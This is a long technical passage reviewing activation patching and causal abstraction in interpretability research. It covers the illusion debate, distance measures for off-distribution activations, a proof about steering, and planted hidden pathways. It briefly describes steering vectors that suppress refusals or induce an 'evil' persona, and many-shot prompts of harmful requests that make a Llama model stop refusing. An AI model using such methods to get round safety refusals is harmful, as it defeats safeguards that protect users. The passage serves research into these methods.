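Causal abstraction is a broader theory of when a simple program correctly describes a complicated network. The main requirement is that changing a variable in the program has the same result as making the corresponding change in the network. A blog post by the Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. On the input [1, 3, 5], the program's intermediate sum is 4 and its output is 9. On [4, 5, 6], the intermediate sum is 9 and the output is 15. If we copy the intermediate sum from the second run into the first, the program gives 9 + 5 = 14.

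The experimenter then copies the activation that supposedly holds the intermediate sum from one of the same two runs into the other. An output of 14 is evidence for the hypothesis, and it is more informative than 9 or 15 because neither original run produced 14. The patched state could even be natural here, since the input [4, 5, 5] has the same intermediate sum and third number. No real input corresponds in this way to (1, 0, 5) in the three-unit network.

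The theory does restrict which values an experimenter may copy. Geiger and colleagues match an activation to a value of a program variable only if some input produces that activation. They contrast this with activation steering, in which researchers change hidden vectors to control what a model writes. Steering can act on a vector that is the same for every input, even though swapping that vector between two inputs would change nothing. They think steering may show how to control a network's reasoning without showing how the network reasons.

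This suggests a rule that a patch may create an unnatural combination of values, but each value should be natural. The rule allows (1, 0, 5), where every unit holds a value it takes on some real input. It seems to exclude the illusory patch, which produces (3, 2, 1), because the second unit is 0 on every real input.

But the outcome depends on the coordinates. The illusory patch copies the value 5/√2 along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from the real input 5. Makelov and colleagues' rotated coordinates include this direction as an axis, alongside (−1, 1, −2)/√6 and (−1, 1, 1)/√3. In these coordinates, all three values in the illusory patch are natural. The patch to the third unit breaks the rule, because its value along the last axis is 4/√3, while every real input gives 0. Each patch relies on a dormant direction in the coordinates where the other follows the rule.

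Lange, Makelov and Nanda (2023) made a related concession about GPT-2 in *An interpretability illusion for activation patching*, an earlier account of the same work. If we treated the layer 8 MLP and the S-Inhibition heads as a single component, patching the MLP direction would no longer take that component's output off-distribution. They accepted that calling the result an illusion is a judgment call that depends on treating heads and MLP layers as separate units, and that someone could instead say the patching worked as intended.

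### Does the null-space test reject a correct direction?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, published their reply in January 2024. Their main technical objection is to a test Makelov and colleagues used, which removes the null-space part of a direction and checks whether the patch still works.

Let d be the source activation minus the target activation. A patch along v changes the layer's output by (d · v) W_out v. Wu and colleagues split v into a null-space part, v_null, which W_out sends to zero, and the remainder, v_row, which lies in what mathematicians call the row space. The change in output is then:

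(d · v_null) W_out v_row + (d · v_row) W_out v_row

In the first term, a difference between the prompts along the null-space part pushes the activation along the row-space part, which is how an illusory patch works. In the second term, the push comes from a difference along the row-space part itself. Patching along v_row alone removes the first term, and Makelov and colleagues took a large loss of effect as evidence of an illusion.

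Wu and colleagues apply the test to the third unit of the toy network, the direction (0, 0, 1), which everyone regards as correct. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the direction's null-space part is (0, −0.4, 0.8) and its row-space part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). With d = (4, 0, 4), the dot product of d with the null-space part is 3.2, and with the row-space part it is 0.8. The full patch raises the output from 1 to 5, but the row-space part alone raises it only to 1.8. The correct direction loses four fifths of its effect and so fails the test.

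The calculation is flawed because the patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of only about 0.45. The effect of the patch scales with the square of the direction's length, which here is 0.2 and accounts for the entire loss. At length 1, the row-space part gives an output of 5 and the third unit passes. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code does rescale the parts to length 1, but they say this would make the gap larger, when it actually removes the gap.

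Even so, the test cannot identify the correct direction in this network. The network's output is a single number, so the row space contains only one direction, (0, 2, 1). Patching along that direction at length 1 replaces everything the output depends on, so it always gives 5, even when we started from the illusory direction. Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the correct direction's 1.8. Wu and colleagues are right that the test fails here, though not for the reason they give. The problem is less serious in GPT-2 small, where the row space of an MLP layer has 768 dimensions and different directions can have very different row-space parts.

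### Null directions also vary on real inputs

Wu and colleagues generalize from the example. Real inputs produce only a limited set of activations at any layer, and the earlier layers determine the shape of that set. Nothing prevents those layers from producing variation along null directions, which don't affect later layers, so a faithful representation of a feature will usually vary partly along them. The researchers regard the so-called illusions as facts about how networks distribute information over many neurons, and think interpretability methods should be able to find them.

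A large null-space component is no reason for suspicion. The null space takes up about three quarters of the neuron space in a GPT-2 small MLP, so a random direction would have about three quarters of its squared length there. The direction that DAS found in layer 8 had only about 42%.

However, at length 1 the test does not penalise a direction merely for having a null-space part. Suppose that v points along d. The full patch then replaces the target activation with the source activation and changes the output by W_out d. Patching along the row-space part adds only the row-space part of d, which changes the output by the same amount because W_out sends the rest to zero. A direction that follows the natural difference between two prompts therefore passes, however large its null-space part is. A direction loses its effect when its row-space part differs too little between the prompts, which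 makes that part dormant.

The layer 8 direction lost most of its effect in this way, and patching every neuron in the layer, which copies the whole natural difference, did not weaken the right answer at all. The geometry Wu and colleagues describe explains why such a direction exists but does not show that the model uses the direction on real prompts.

Wu and colleagues also suggest that the toy network may have more than one correct description. Rotating only its first two units turns the output into x − x + x, where the second copy of the input cancels the first. The illusory patch changes the first copy and the ordinary patch changes the third, and either one makes the output 5. They point out that patching the remaining units can help to distinguish competing descriptions. In these coordinates, patching the cancelling copy gives −3, whereas patching the original second unit has no effect.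 But the rotation in which Makelov and colleagues found one carrier, one disconnected axis and one dormant axis has the same structure as the original network, so patching its axes one by one gives no reason to prefer either description.

### Are the effects in GPT-2 too small to matter?

Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from real language models is weak. They repeated the search for the name-order signal in GPT-2 small and got almost the same results as Makelov and colleagues. Interchange intervention accuracy was about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in that layer's MLP, and the two groups disagree about what the 4% means.

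Makelov and colleagues reported MLP scores between 0% and 4.2%. Wu and colleagues treat 4% as a failure because the model's own accuracy on the task is 91.6%, and because they got about 85% in their earlier study of Alpaca, a language model they tested on a simple reasoning task. The Alpaca figure held up even on data quite unlike the data they had used to find the subspace.

Wu and colleagues' own results make that interpretation hard to accept. When they ran DAS on each attention head in layer 8 separately, every head scored 0%, including heads 6 and 10, which Wang and colleagues had identified as S-Inhibition heads. Leaving either of these two out of a joint search over all the layer's heads reduced accuracy the most, yet the two together scored below 20%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread across heads. If a score of 0% is compatible with head 6 being important, a score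 of 4% cannot show that the MLP is irrelevant. Makelov and colleagues also believe that this MLP plays no real part in the task, but they rely on other evidence, such as the experiment with random weights.

Using more dimensions raised interchange accuracy in the MLP only modestly. With 100 dimensions, Makelov and colleagues reached 13% in the MLP and 89% in the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues also object to the percentage fall in logit difference, because it can be large when nothing important has changed. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half but the model still prefers the same name. The objection is fair when the original logit difference is close to zero, but in this experiment it averaged about 3.5. A fall of 46.7% from there takes the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1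 down to roughly 6 to 1. The model usually still prefers the right name, but with much less confidence. Wu and colleagues do, however, say they welcome alternatives to interchange intervention accuracy, including comparisons of logit differences.

They have two further objections. The first is that Makelov and colleagues rely on how activations are distributed, although an activation can correlate strongly with a concept yet have little effect on the output. This would be a serious problem if the distributions were the only evidence, but Makelov and colleagues tested the direction's effect on the output separately, by patching. The distributions are still relevant because whether a direction is dormant depends partly on its distribution on real inputs.

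The objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction supports only the trivial hypothesis that the model returns the source prompt's answer, and that many directions could probably satisfy this hypothesis. They would train on many facts and test on others. Their objection limits what the experiment implies about DAS used with proper held-out tests, but it doesn't affect the name-order experiment, which used held-out prompts.

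Makelov, Lange and Nanda do not appear to have published a response to the reply. The conference version of their paper came out later in 2024, with Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, as an additional author. It keeps the word "illusion" and the results for the name-order task, and the logit difference is still its main measure. Its main text does not discuss the reply. Makelov and colleagues still recommend checking a subspace with evidence beyond its effect on the model's output.

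The reply gives no good reason to drop that advice. Wu and colleagues say that an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% shows that a hypothesis is faithful to the network's behaviour "under the set of interventions we perform". In the toy network, both the third unit and the illusory direction score 100%. The score correctly describes what both patches do, but it does not show which one acts through the mechanism that produces the output on real inputs.

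## The view that it depends on what the patch is meant to show

In the three-unit network, the illusory patch always gives the intended output, but through a unit that is 0 on every real input. This is not a problem for someone who only wants to control the network's output, but the patch would mislead a researcher who wants to know how the network normally computes it.

Grant and colleagues use this difference to argue that an off-distribution state is harmful only relative to a claim, so nobody can judge a patch without knowing what the researcher wants to conclude from it. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, accepted their paper as an oral presentation in 2026. One of the four authors, Christopher Potts, also co-wrote the reply to Makelov and colleagues.

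They use "divergence" for a patched activation's departure from natural activations. A divergence is harmless if the claim holds despite it, and pernicious if it undermines the claim, for example by activating a hidden pathway or causing a dormant behavioural change. The same divergence can be harmless for one claim and pernicious for another. In their conference slides, they contrast finding "a" pathway that does something with finding "the" pathway that does it. The mean-difference patch that switched on unit 3 does reveal a pathway to the answer "class A", but not the one the network uses for real class A inputs, which never activate unit 3.

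### Changes that later layers ignore

Some divergence has no effect on anything that follows. The slides give the example of a matrix W with rows (1, −1) and (2, −2), and a change v = (1, 1). Adding v to an activation changes the first output by 1 − 1 = 0 and the second by 2 − 2 = 0, so v is in the null-space of W. Grant and colleagues extend this idea from matrices to any function ψ and any set X of activations:

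N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}

The behavioural null-space is the set of changes that we can add to every activation in X without altering the output of ψ, which is usually all the layers from the patch onwards. This set need not be a linear subspace. For example, if ψ(h) = ReLU(h − 0.5) and X contains only h = 0, adding 0.5 leaves the output at 0, but adding 1 raises it to 0.5.

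Grant and colleagues' main example of harmless divergence is a behaviourally binary subspace, a part of the activation that affects later layers only through the signs of its values. Suppose an activation holds two numbers, a and b, and the later layers output a if b is positive and 0 otherwise. On real inputs, a is always positive and b has the same size as a but can have either sign, as in (1, 1), (4, 4) and (4, −4). Patching b from (1, 1) into (4, 4) gives (4, 1), which no real input produces, but the output is still 4 because b is still positive. The unfamiliar size of b therefore doesn't undermine a claim about which directions the later layers use.

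The choice of X matters even here. The patch changed the activation by (0, −3). If we add the same change to (1, 1), b becomes negative and the output falls from 1 to 0. The change is therefore in the behavioural null-space if X contains only (4, 4), but not if X contains all natural activations.

### The same output from different steps

A change can alter the steps inside a function without changing its output. In the matrix example, v raises the first input's contribution to the first output by 1 and lowers the second input's contribution by 1. This doesn't affect a claim about the whole multiplication, but a researcher measuring the first input's normal contribution would get a figure that is too high by 1. The same can happen across layers if a patch activates a unit in one layer and a later layer cancels its effect. The model's answer would be normal, but a description of the layers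 in between based on that run would be wrong.

The behavioural null-space is also of limited use for judging patches that succeed by changing the output. Grant and colleagues suggest a test for researchers willing to treat null divergence as harmless and all other divergence as harmful. The researcher finds a natural point near the patched activation, takes the difference between the two as the divergence, and adds it to a range of natural activations. If any output changes by more than a set tolerance, the divergence counts as harmful.

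We can try this on the three-unit network, whose natural activations all have the form (x, 0, x):

- The correct patch gives (1, 0, 5). The nearest natural point is (3, 0, 3), so the divergence is (−2, 0, 2), which changes the output by 2.
- The illusory patch gives (3, 2, 1). The nearest natural point is (2, 0, 2), so the divergence is (1, 2, −1), which changes the output by 3.

The test labels both patches harmful, although the first correctly identifies the unit that carries the signal. Divergence within the null-space is a good reason to trust a claim about the whole of ψ, but divergence outside it does not prove the claim wrong. Grant and colleagues say only that divergence outside the null-space is "potentially pernicious".

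On this view, no single list of harmless divergences could fit every claim. If we list every divergence that is harmless to one claim, we can then change the claim so that it permits a divergence we had excluded, which makes the list incomplete. A single list would work only if we decided that some scientific claims matter more than others. A researcher may even change an activation within its supposed null-space on purpose, to check that the change doesn't affect later layers.

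### What each kind of claim needs

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims by the evidence they require, using the example of a language model refusing a request. If a classifier can predict refusals from a layer's activations, information about refusal is available there. If an intervention on the layer produces refusals, this shows that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result establishes that the researchers have found the refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards).

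Their scheme does not treat off-distribution states separately. The table applies Grant and colleagues' position to five claims that researchers often want to make from patches.

| Claim | What it needs | Does an off-distribution state threaten it? |
|---|---|---|
| The site can control the output | The intervention works reliably in the contexts where people will use it | Not in itself, though it may cause side effects in untested contexts |
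| Information is present at the site | Natural activations there vary with the information | Very little, if the patched values come from real runs |
| The model's own mechanism uses the site in this way | The patch works through computation that also occurs on real inputs | Yes, directly |
| The component matters by a given amount | The other components respond as they would in the situation the figure describes | Yes, it can make the figure too large or too small |
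| The effect will hold elsewhere | Tests on other prompts and with other components changed | Yes, but a natural state is no guarantee either |

A ROME edit meant to control a model's output can change a fact through a dormant pathway and still be a good edit. Sparse autoencoders re-express an activation as a combination of a few learned features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, concludes that a feature can remain useful for control even when the explanation of its role is wrong. An edit made for control should be judged by how it compares with other methods, whether it has side effects and whether it lasts. In one benchmark the survey discusses, the task was to make a model answer in a chosen language. Adding an average difference between activations scored 84.5, and the corresponding edit to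 sparse autoencoder features scored 42.3. The first method was better for control, whether or not it produced natural activations.

**Information.** Even an illusory direction can pass this test, because a patch along it has an effect only if the two runs differ along that direction. The claim would be less secure if the experimenter had invented the replacement vector instead of taking it from a real run. A patch that has no effect is also poor evidence that information is absent. In the three-unit network, patching the first unit does nothing even though that unit holds the input exactly.

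Liu and Chen call an intervention pernicious for a claim about mechanism if its result depends on later computation that does not occur in natural runs with the same output. The illusory patch in the three-unit network fails by this standard because it needs the second unit to be active. But using only natural activations would not make the claim safe, because two other problems can arise without an off-distribution state. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that experimenters can miss a cause when another one is sufficient to produce the same effect. The output may also depend on B, and B on A, without the output depending on A.

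A patch meant to measure how much a component contributes can understate the amount. Suppose an attention head normally adds 1 to the logit difference, and other heads compensate when an experimenter disables it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this backup behaviour replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. The measured loss would then be about 0.3, which is the correct effect of disabling the head but less than the head normally contributes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that measured effects can also include interactions with other components. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) adds that a reported effect is an average over the intervention tests the researchers chose, so other tests could give a different figure.

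A patch may be meant to show what would happen on other prompts, or on the same prompt with another part of the model changed. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching gives no information about behaviour outside the prompts tested. For the second case, Kadu and colleagues imagine a head whose patch moves the logit difference by 0.5, and ask whether it would still do so if an earlier head changed. Patching one site at a time generally cannot answer that, however natural each patched vector is.

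### Does relativity to claims settle the dispute?

Considering what a patch is meant to show settles part of the dispute over off-distribution patching. Makelov and colleagues' main finding is that a patch can manipulate behaviour without identifying the features behind it. This is compatible with the view that patching off-distribution is legitimate.

But the two camps also disagree about mechanism claims themselves. Wu and colleagues limit a perfect interchange intervention accuracy to the interventions performed, and in the same sentence say that it "provides transparent insights into the neural network's causal mechanisms". Saying that harm depends on the claim does not resolve the disagreement, because both camps are talking about the same kind of claim.

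The rest of the dispute is about what published papers claim. Liu and Chen describe the mechanism claim as the most common one, though they give no count. Lin and Liu (2026) come closest to a count in *Position*, where they examined ten interpretability papers for causal claims and the assumptions behind them. Eight of the ten abstracts only implied a causal claim, and the other two made one explicitly without stating what justified it. No paper had a section setting out its assumptions, although six partly discussed them. Five treated a performance measure as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions needed to justify this, and three more partly did so.

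Lin and Liu chose these papers by hand, and only one person coded them. They then had two people code 30 papers, but only from details such as titles and abstracts. They report that none of the 30 had a section on assumptions, though the coders could hardly have told this from an abstract. Between 19 and 26 of the papers offered a performance measure in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. On the stricter count, only two of the seven activation patching papers did this, compared with all three on causal abstraction, the approach behind DAS. Lin and Liu think earlier work on illusions may have made patching researchers more careful.

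These samples are too small to show how common each of the five claims is, and the audit did not sort papers by claim. But papers that only imply their claims are a practical problem for Grant and colleagues' position. If a paper does not make clear whether it is about control or mechanism, readers cannot tell whether an off-distribution state undermines its conclusion. A researcher could also present a patch as evidence of mechanism, then say it was only meant to show control when someone finds a hidden pathway. Judging divergence by what a patch is meant to show is useful only if researchers commit to a claim first.

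Grant and colleagues suggest that sufficiently large sets of test interventions will be enough for many practical projects. This is reasonable for claims about control, since more tests can reveal failures and side effects. But testing more inputs is not enough to support a claim about mechanism, because the illusory patch in the three-unit network would pass on any number of them.

Once it is clear what a patch is meant to show, the remaining disagreements are largely factual. One is how far patched activations are from natural ones in ordinary experiments, which the theorem about patch-closed sets does not settle. Another is how often successful patches work through mechanisms the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues expect illusory directions to be widespread, whereas Wu and colleagues find the evidence weak. Grant and colleagues show that such cases are possible but do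 not estimate how common they are.

Researchers making claims about amounts or about effects elsewhere need to know whether an effect measured with one patch stays the same when other parts of the model change. It is also unclear whether better methods can remove the problem. Grant and colleagues expect keeping patched activations closer to natural ones to reduce the risk of hidden pathways, but do not claim it will eliminate them.

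## How far patched activations lie from natural ones

A vector that no input produces may differ from natural activations by only a rounding error or by many times a feature's usual strength. Researchers measure this difference in several ways, and the same vector can be close to natural activations by one measure and far from them by another.

### Measures of distance

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and the norm ratio is one vector's length divided by the other's. Researchers usually use both to compare a patched activation with the one it replaced. Both measures equal 1 when the vectors are identical.

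Other measures compare the patched activation with a sample of natural ones:

- Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance to the closest activation in the sample.
- Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the sample's mean, with deviations counting for more in directions where natural activations vary less.
- For the distance to a local principal-component plane, the researcher fits a flat surface through a group of neighbouring natural activations, keeping the directions in which they vary most, and measures how far the patched activation lies off it.
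- Kernel density estimation places a Gaussian bump on every natural activation and adds up their heights at the patched one. A low total means that few natural activations are nearby.

Suppose the natural sample is (100, −3, 0), (100, −1, 0), (100, 1, 0) and (100, 3, 0), and a patch changes the third vector to (100, 1, 2). No real input produces this vector, because the last coordinate is always 0 on real inputs.

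| Measure | Patched activation | Natural activations |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.9998 with the original | As low as 0.9982 with each other |
| Norm ratio | 1.0002 | Up to 1.0004 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 2 | 2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Infinite | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| Distance to local plane | 2 | 0 |
| Kernel density, as a share of the original's (bump width 2) | 61% | 75% to 100% |

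The cosine similarity and norm ratio look normal because the large first coordinate, which all the vectors share, dominates both. The nearest-neighbour distance looks normal because the natural activations are just as far from each other. The kernel density depends on the width of the bumps. At a width of 0.5, the patched activation's share falls from 61% to 0.03%. Only the Mahalanobis distance and the local plane clearly flag the patched activation.

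Those two measures fail in other cases. The mean of a sample always has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, even if no natural activation is near it. Distance from the local plane doesn't measure movement along it, so (100, 30, 0) scores 0 although its second coordinate is ten times larger than any natural value. The plane can also have too few dimensions. Liu and Chen build theirs from 30 neighbours, so it has at most 29 dimensions, and new natural activations with thousands of dimensions will usually lie off it too.

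The earth mover's distance between two sets of activations is the smallest average distance we would have to move the members of one set to turn it into the other. Because it is an average, moving one activation in a hundred by 10 units adds at most 0.1. It also does not depend on which activation came from which input. If half the natural activations are 0 and half are 4, a patch that swaps the 0s and 4s leaves the distance at zero.

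None of these measures, applied at the patched site, can detect that a natural vector has been patched into the wrong run. Makelov and colleagues copied whole vectors between prompts with reordered names. Those vectors would pass any reasonable test of distance, but they often made the model prefer the wrong name.

### Testing the unnatural part separately

When we applied Grant and colleagues' test to the three-unit network, we measured divergence from the nearest natural point. Their full procedure, Algorithm 1, measures it from a local plane. The researcher fits an r-dimensional plane to the n natural activations of the intended class closest to the patched one. The off-manifold part of the patch, v, is the difference between the patched activation and its projection onto the plane. As before, v counts as harmful if adding it to any activation in an evaluation set changes the output by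 more than a chosen tolerance.

We can try this on their mean-difference example, in which the case 1 patch worked through a hidden pathway, unit 3, and the case 2 patch did not. With both class A vectors as neighbours and r = 1, the plane is the line through them. The off-manifold part is then (0, 0, 0, −0.5) in case 1 and (0, 0, 0, 0.5) in case 2. Adding these to the four natural vectors changes the score as follows:

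| Natural vector | Change in case 1 | Change in case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.25 |

With all four vectors and a tolerance of 0.3, the algorithm correctly labels case 1 harmful and case 2 harmless. With a tolerance of 0.1, it labels both harmful. If the evaluation set contains only class B vectors, a tolerance of 0.1 mislabels both cases, because unit 3 stays off when we add v to either class B vector.

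The result therefore depends on choices left to the researcher. The method also tests only the part of the patch that lies off the plane, so an extreme movement along the plane gives v = 0 and passes. Grant and colleagues warn that the method is approximate, especially where a patch causes changes that appear only in other contexts.

### Measurements in Llama models

Earlier evidence of divergence was indirect and came from attention patterns in runs corrupted with Gaussian noise. Grant and colleagues measured it for three kinds of intervention:

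| Intervention | Model and layer | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a mean difference | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over all layers | 100 contexts, four token positions each |
| Replacing activations with sparse autoencoder reconstructions | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, layer 25 | 2,000 vectors |
| Boundless DAS, which also learns how many directions to patch | A Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, at the layer used in an earlier study by Wu and colleagues | 1,000 vectors |

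For each of the three interventions, they collected natural activations that the intervention was meant to approximate. The baseline was the earth mover's distance between these activations and the original natural ones. In all three cases, the set of altered activations was further from the original set than the baseline distance. The distances appear only in charts.

For mean differences, they plotted layer 10 because it had the smallest earth mover's distance. They noted that this distance did not always match how far apart the sets looked in the plots. Some disagreement is unsurprising, since the plots show only two dimensions.

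The three results have different causes. Adding a mean difference moves every activation by the same vector. On the examples used to calculate that vector, the patched set has the same mean as the natural set, so any remaining distance comes from differences in the shape of the two sets. A sparse autoencoder reconstruction uses only one prompt, and its divergence is reconstruction error. Of the three methods, only Boundless DAS combines activations from two runs.

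These measurements support Grant and colleagues' claim that divergence is common across several methods. However, none of the tests covers the common experiment of copying an attention head's whole output between matched prompts, so they do not show how far a typical head patch moves the model from its natural states.

### Steered activations match no prompt

Activation steering usually adds a fixed vector to a model's activations at every token position. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved that, with probability 1, no prompt produces the resulting activations.

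A model with a finite vocabulary and a limited prompt length can receive only finitely many prompts, so at any layer these prompts produce a finite set of points in a continuous space. Almost every point in that space corresponds to no prompt, but the proof must still rule out steering that moves one of the points in the set exactly onto another.

For any two prompts, let g(Θ) be the squared distance between the steered activation on the first and the natural activation on the second, where Θ is the model's weights. The proof relies on g being real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that has probability 0. The proof therefore needs only one choice of weights for which g is not zero, and Mishra and colleagues construct one.

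The proof covers random steering vectors and the usual kind, computed as the difference between two mean activations, each taken over at least two prompts. If someone instead chooses a vector to force a match at one token position, the activations almost surely differ at the next position.

The proof assumes that the MLP's nonlinear function is real-analytic, which is true of GELU but not of ReLU. It also assumes that training started from random weights and took a finite number of gradient descent steps, and that arithmetic is exact, whereas real models round their numbers.

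The theorem covers only exact matches, so it doesn't measure how far an activation lies from natural ones. It would apply equally to a steering vector shrunk to a billionth of its size, which would hardly affect the model. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches for future work. The theorem also doesn't imply that ordinary patched vectors are unnatural, since a whole activation copied from another prompt is exactly the one the model produced on that prompt.

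Their experiments give a rough idea of the distance. They tested three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, using two steering vectors and ten prompts for each. One vector suppresses refusals and the other induces an "evil" persona. An algorithm tried every token in the vocabulary at each position to find the one that produced a given activation. It recovered every prompt from natural activations but failed at the first token on every steered prompt. When the researchers took the nearest token at each position instead, they usually recovered the original prompt, which produced the unsteered behaviour when run. So steering clearly moved the activations away from those of the original prompt, but not towards those of another prompt of the same length.

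They also tried prompts that began with up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers. With 32 or more examples, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct often stopped refusing, as it did under steering, but its activations were further from the steered ones than when the prompt had no examples.

### Similar drift at two positions in Gemma 3

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used a control position in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* to argue that off-distribution states did not explain their results. They asked Google's Gemma 3 27B how confident it was in an answer it had given, and suspected that the model stored its confidence at the newline token immediately after the answer.

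In the corrupted run, replacing the embeddings of the answer tokens with averages reduced the model's stated confidence to the lowest class. Restoring the clean residual stream vector at one position in layer 25 then recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence when that position was the newline, and −1.4% when it was the next token, the control.

Kumaran and colleagues found that the clean and corrupted vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.999 at both the newline and the control position. Their norm ratio was 0.94 at the newline and 0.98 at the control. The researchers compared these figures with differences between natural activations at the same position on different questions, using a set of 3,000 trials. At the newline, the middle 90% of natural pairs had cosine similarities between 0.998 and 0.999 and norm ratios between 0.90 and 1.10. The researchers conclude that generic off-distribution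 effects cannot explain why only the newline patch worked.

The comparison is evidence against the explanation that any change of about this size after the answer would restore confidence. It cannot rule out a hidden pathway that starts at the newline, because two changes can have the same cosine similarity but point in different directions, and later layers may use one position and ignore the other.

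The patching figures measure how much the patch changed. The restored vector was natural because it came from a clean run, but its combination with corrupted vectors elsewhere may have been unnatural, and the figures do not measure that.

Cosine similarity is a particularly weak measure here. A value of 0.998 is an angle of about 3.6 degrees, so natural activations at the newline nearly all point the same way, whether or not the model is confident. A change that matters for confidence can therefore leave the cosine almost unchanged, and so could a harmful unnatural change.

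Kumaran and colleagues also describe their steering experiments as well within the natural range, but this is true only of the weaker setting they measured. The stronger one added a vector with 15% of the activation's length, which gave cosine similarities of 0.992 to 0.995 at the two positions, below the natural 5th percentiles of 0.998 and 0.997.

Their swap experiment, which copied the newline vector from one question into the run on another, is a better control. Vectors from questions with the opposite confidence level shifted the model's rating towards that level, and the shift exceeded the disruption caused by vectors from questions with the same level. Both kinds of swap combine runs on different questions, so generic disruption doesn't explain the direction of the shift.

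### Why a fixed cut-off fails

To decide whether a distance is unusual, a researcher needs to know what distances natural activations have. With μ as the natural mean and Σ as the covariance matrix, which describes how natural activations vary in every direction, the Mahalanobis distance of an activation h is:

D = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

D² is the sum of the squared deviations in d independent directions, each scaled to average 1 over natural activations. D² therefore averages d, the number of dimensions, over those activations. If the activations are Gaussian and d is large, D is nearly always close to √d. For GPT-2 small's residual stream, which has 768 dimensions, D would be about 28, with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

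A cut-off of 2 is sensible in one dimension, where it flags about 5% of natural values. The share rises quickly with more dimensions:

| Dimensions | Natural Gaussian activations with D above 2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% |
| 2 | 13.5% |
| 4 | 40.6% |
| 10 | 94.7% |
| 768 | Practically 100% |

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a software library for studying reward models, which score responses when developers train a language model. The library's divergence check fits a Gaussian to each component's natural activations and by default flags a patch if D is above 2. It then labels a flagged patch "pernicious" if the patch's effect is at least 10% of the original difference in reward between the two responses, and "harmless" otherwise.

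The two models that Nadaf tested have 4,096-dimensional residual streams, and the attention and MLP outputs that the library patches are the same size. A typical natural activation would then have a distance of about 64, or 32 times the cut-off. The published formula does not correct for this. Unless the software does so elsewhere, the check will flag nearly every patch. The label would then depend only on the size of the effect, and any component that contributes substantially to the reward would count as pernicious.

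For Gaussian activations, a distance cut-off that flags 5% of natural cases would be about 28.9 in 768 dimensions and 65.2 in 4,096. Real activations may not be Gaussian, so it is safer to measure the distances of natural activations at the same site and use their 95th percentile as the cut-off.

These activations must be separate from the ones used to estimate μ and Σ. With 100 activations in 4,096 dimensions, for example, the estimated covariance has no inverse. A common workaround ignores the directions in which the sample does not vary, but then all 100 activations generally have exactly the same distance, about 9.9, however unusual any of them is. Liu and Chen reduce this problem by computing the distance in 200 principal components and adding a separate term for whatever lies outside them.

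Calibrating a cut-off makes it a meaningful measure of rarity, but Liu and Chen found that distance from natural activations at the patched site poorly predicts which successful patches rely on the wrong mechanism.

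## How often successful patches rely on unnatural mechanisms

Researchers usually have no independent record of how a patch succeeded in an ordinary language model, so they cannot tell whether a large distance, or any other warning sign, is a reliable sign that the patch used the wrong mechanism. In September 2026, Liu and Chen addressed this problem by planting hidden pathways to serve as wrong mechanisms in four pretrained models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). They could switch these pathways off, which let them measure how much each patch depended on them. They then looked for signs of hidden pathways in unmodified versions of the same models.

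### Pathways that no benchmark prompt activates

A planted pathway responds to overshoot, which is how far a patched activation goes beyond its natural range along a chosen direction at the site. The pathway drives MLP neurons two or four layers later, and each natural standard deviation of overshoot changes the logit difference by 3. The benchmark's own prompts produce no overshoot, so the pathway does nothing on them. Liu and Chen confirmed that planting the pathway left all the model's natural answers unchanged in every configuration.

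They built four families of pathway:

- Silent pathways use neurons that are never active on the benchmark prompts.
- Hijack pathways use neurons that are active on those prompts and drive them outside their natural range.
- Distributed pathways spread the drive across neurons but still take individual neurons out of range.
- In-range pathways change 128 neurons together while each one stays within its natural range. Their gain is ten times higher.

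The researchers call silent, hijack and distributed pathways unit-visible, because checking neurons one at a time can reveal them.

The benchmark has two tasks. In the gender task, the model's answer should match the subject's gender, and in the subject-verb agreement task, the verb should match the subject's number. The patches act on the residual stream at the subject or at the last token. Some copy the whole vector from another prompt, others add a mean difference, and the rest use directions from DAS, sometimes mixed with random directions. The researchers trained DAS both on the original models and on models with pathways already planted. They ran about 1.3 million interventions, including later tests without planted pathways.

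An intervention succeeds if the model gives the answer that the patch was meant to produce. To find out why it succeeded, the researchers compare the margin in favour of that answer with the planted pathways on and off. For example, if the margin is 2 with the pathways on and 0.5 with them off, the pathways supplied 1.5 of the 2, or 75%. The researchers call an intervention pathway-dominated if this share is above 50%. A wrong-mechanism success is an intervention that produces the intended answer through a planted pathway.

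### Distance often points the wrong way

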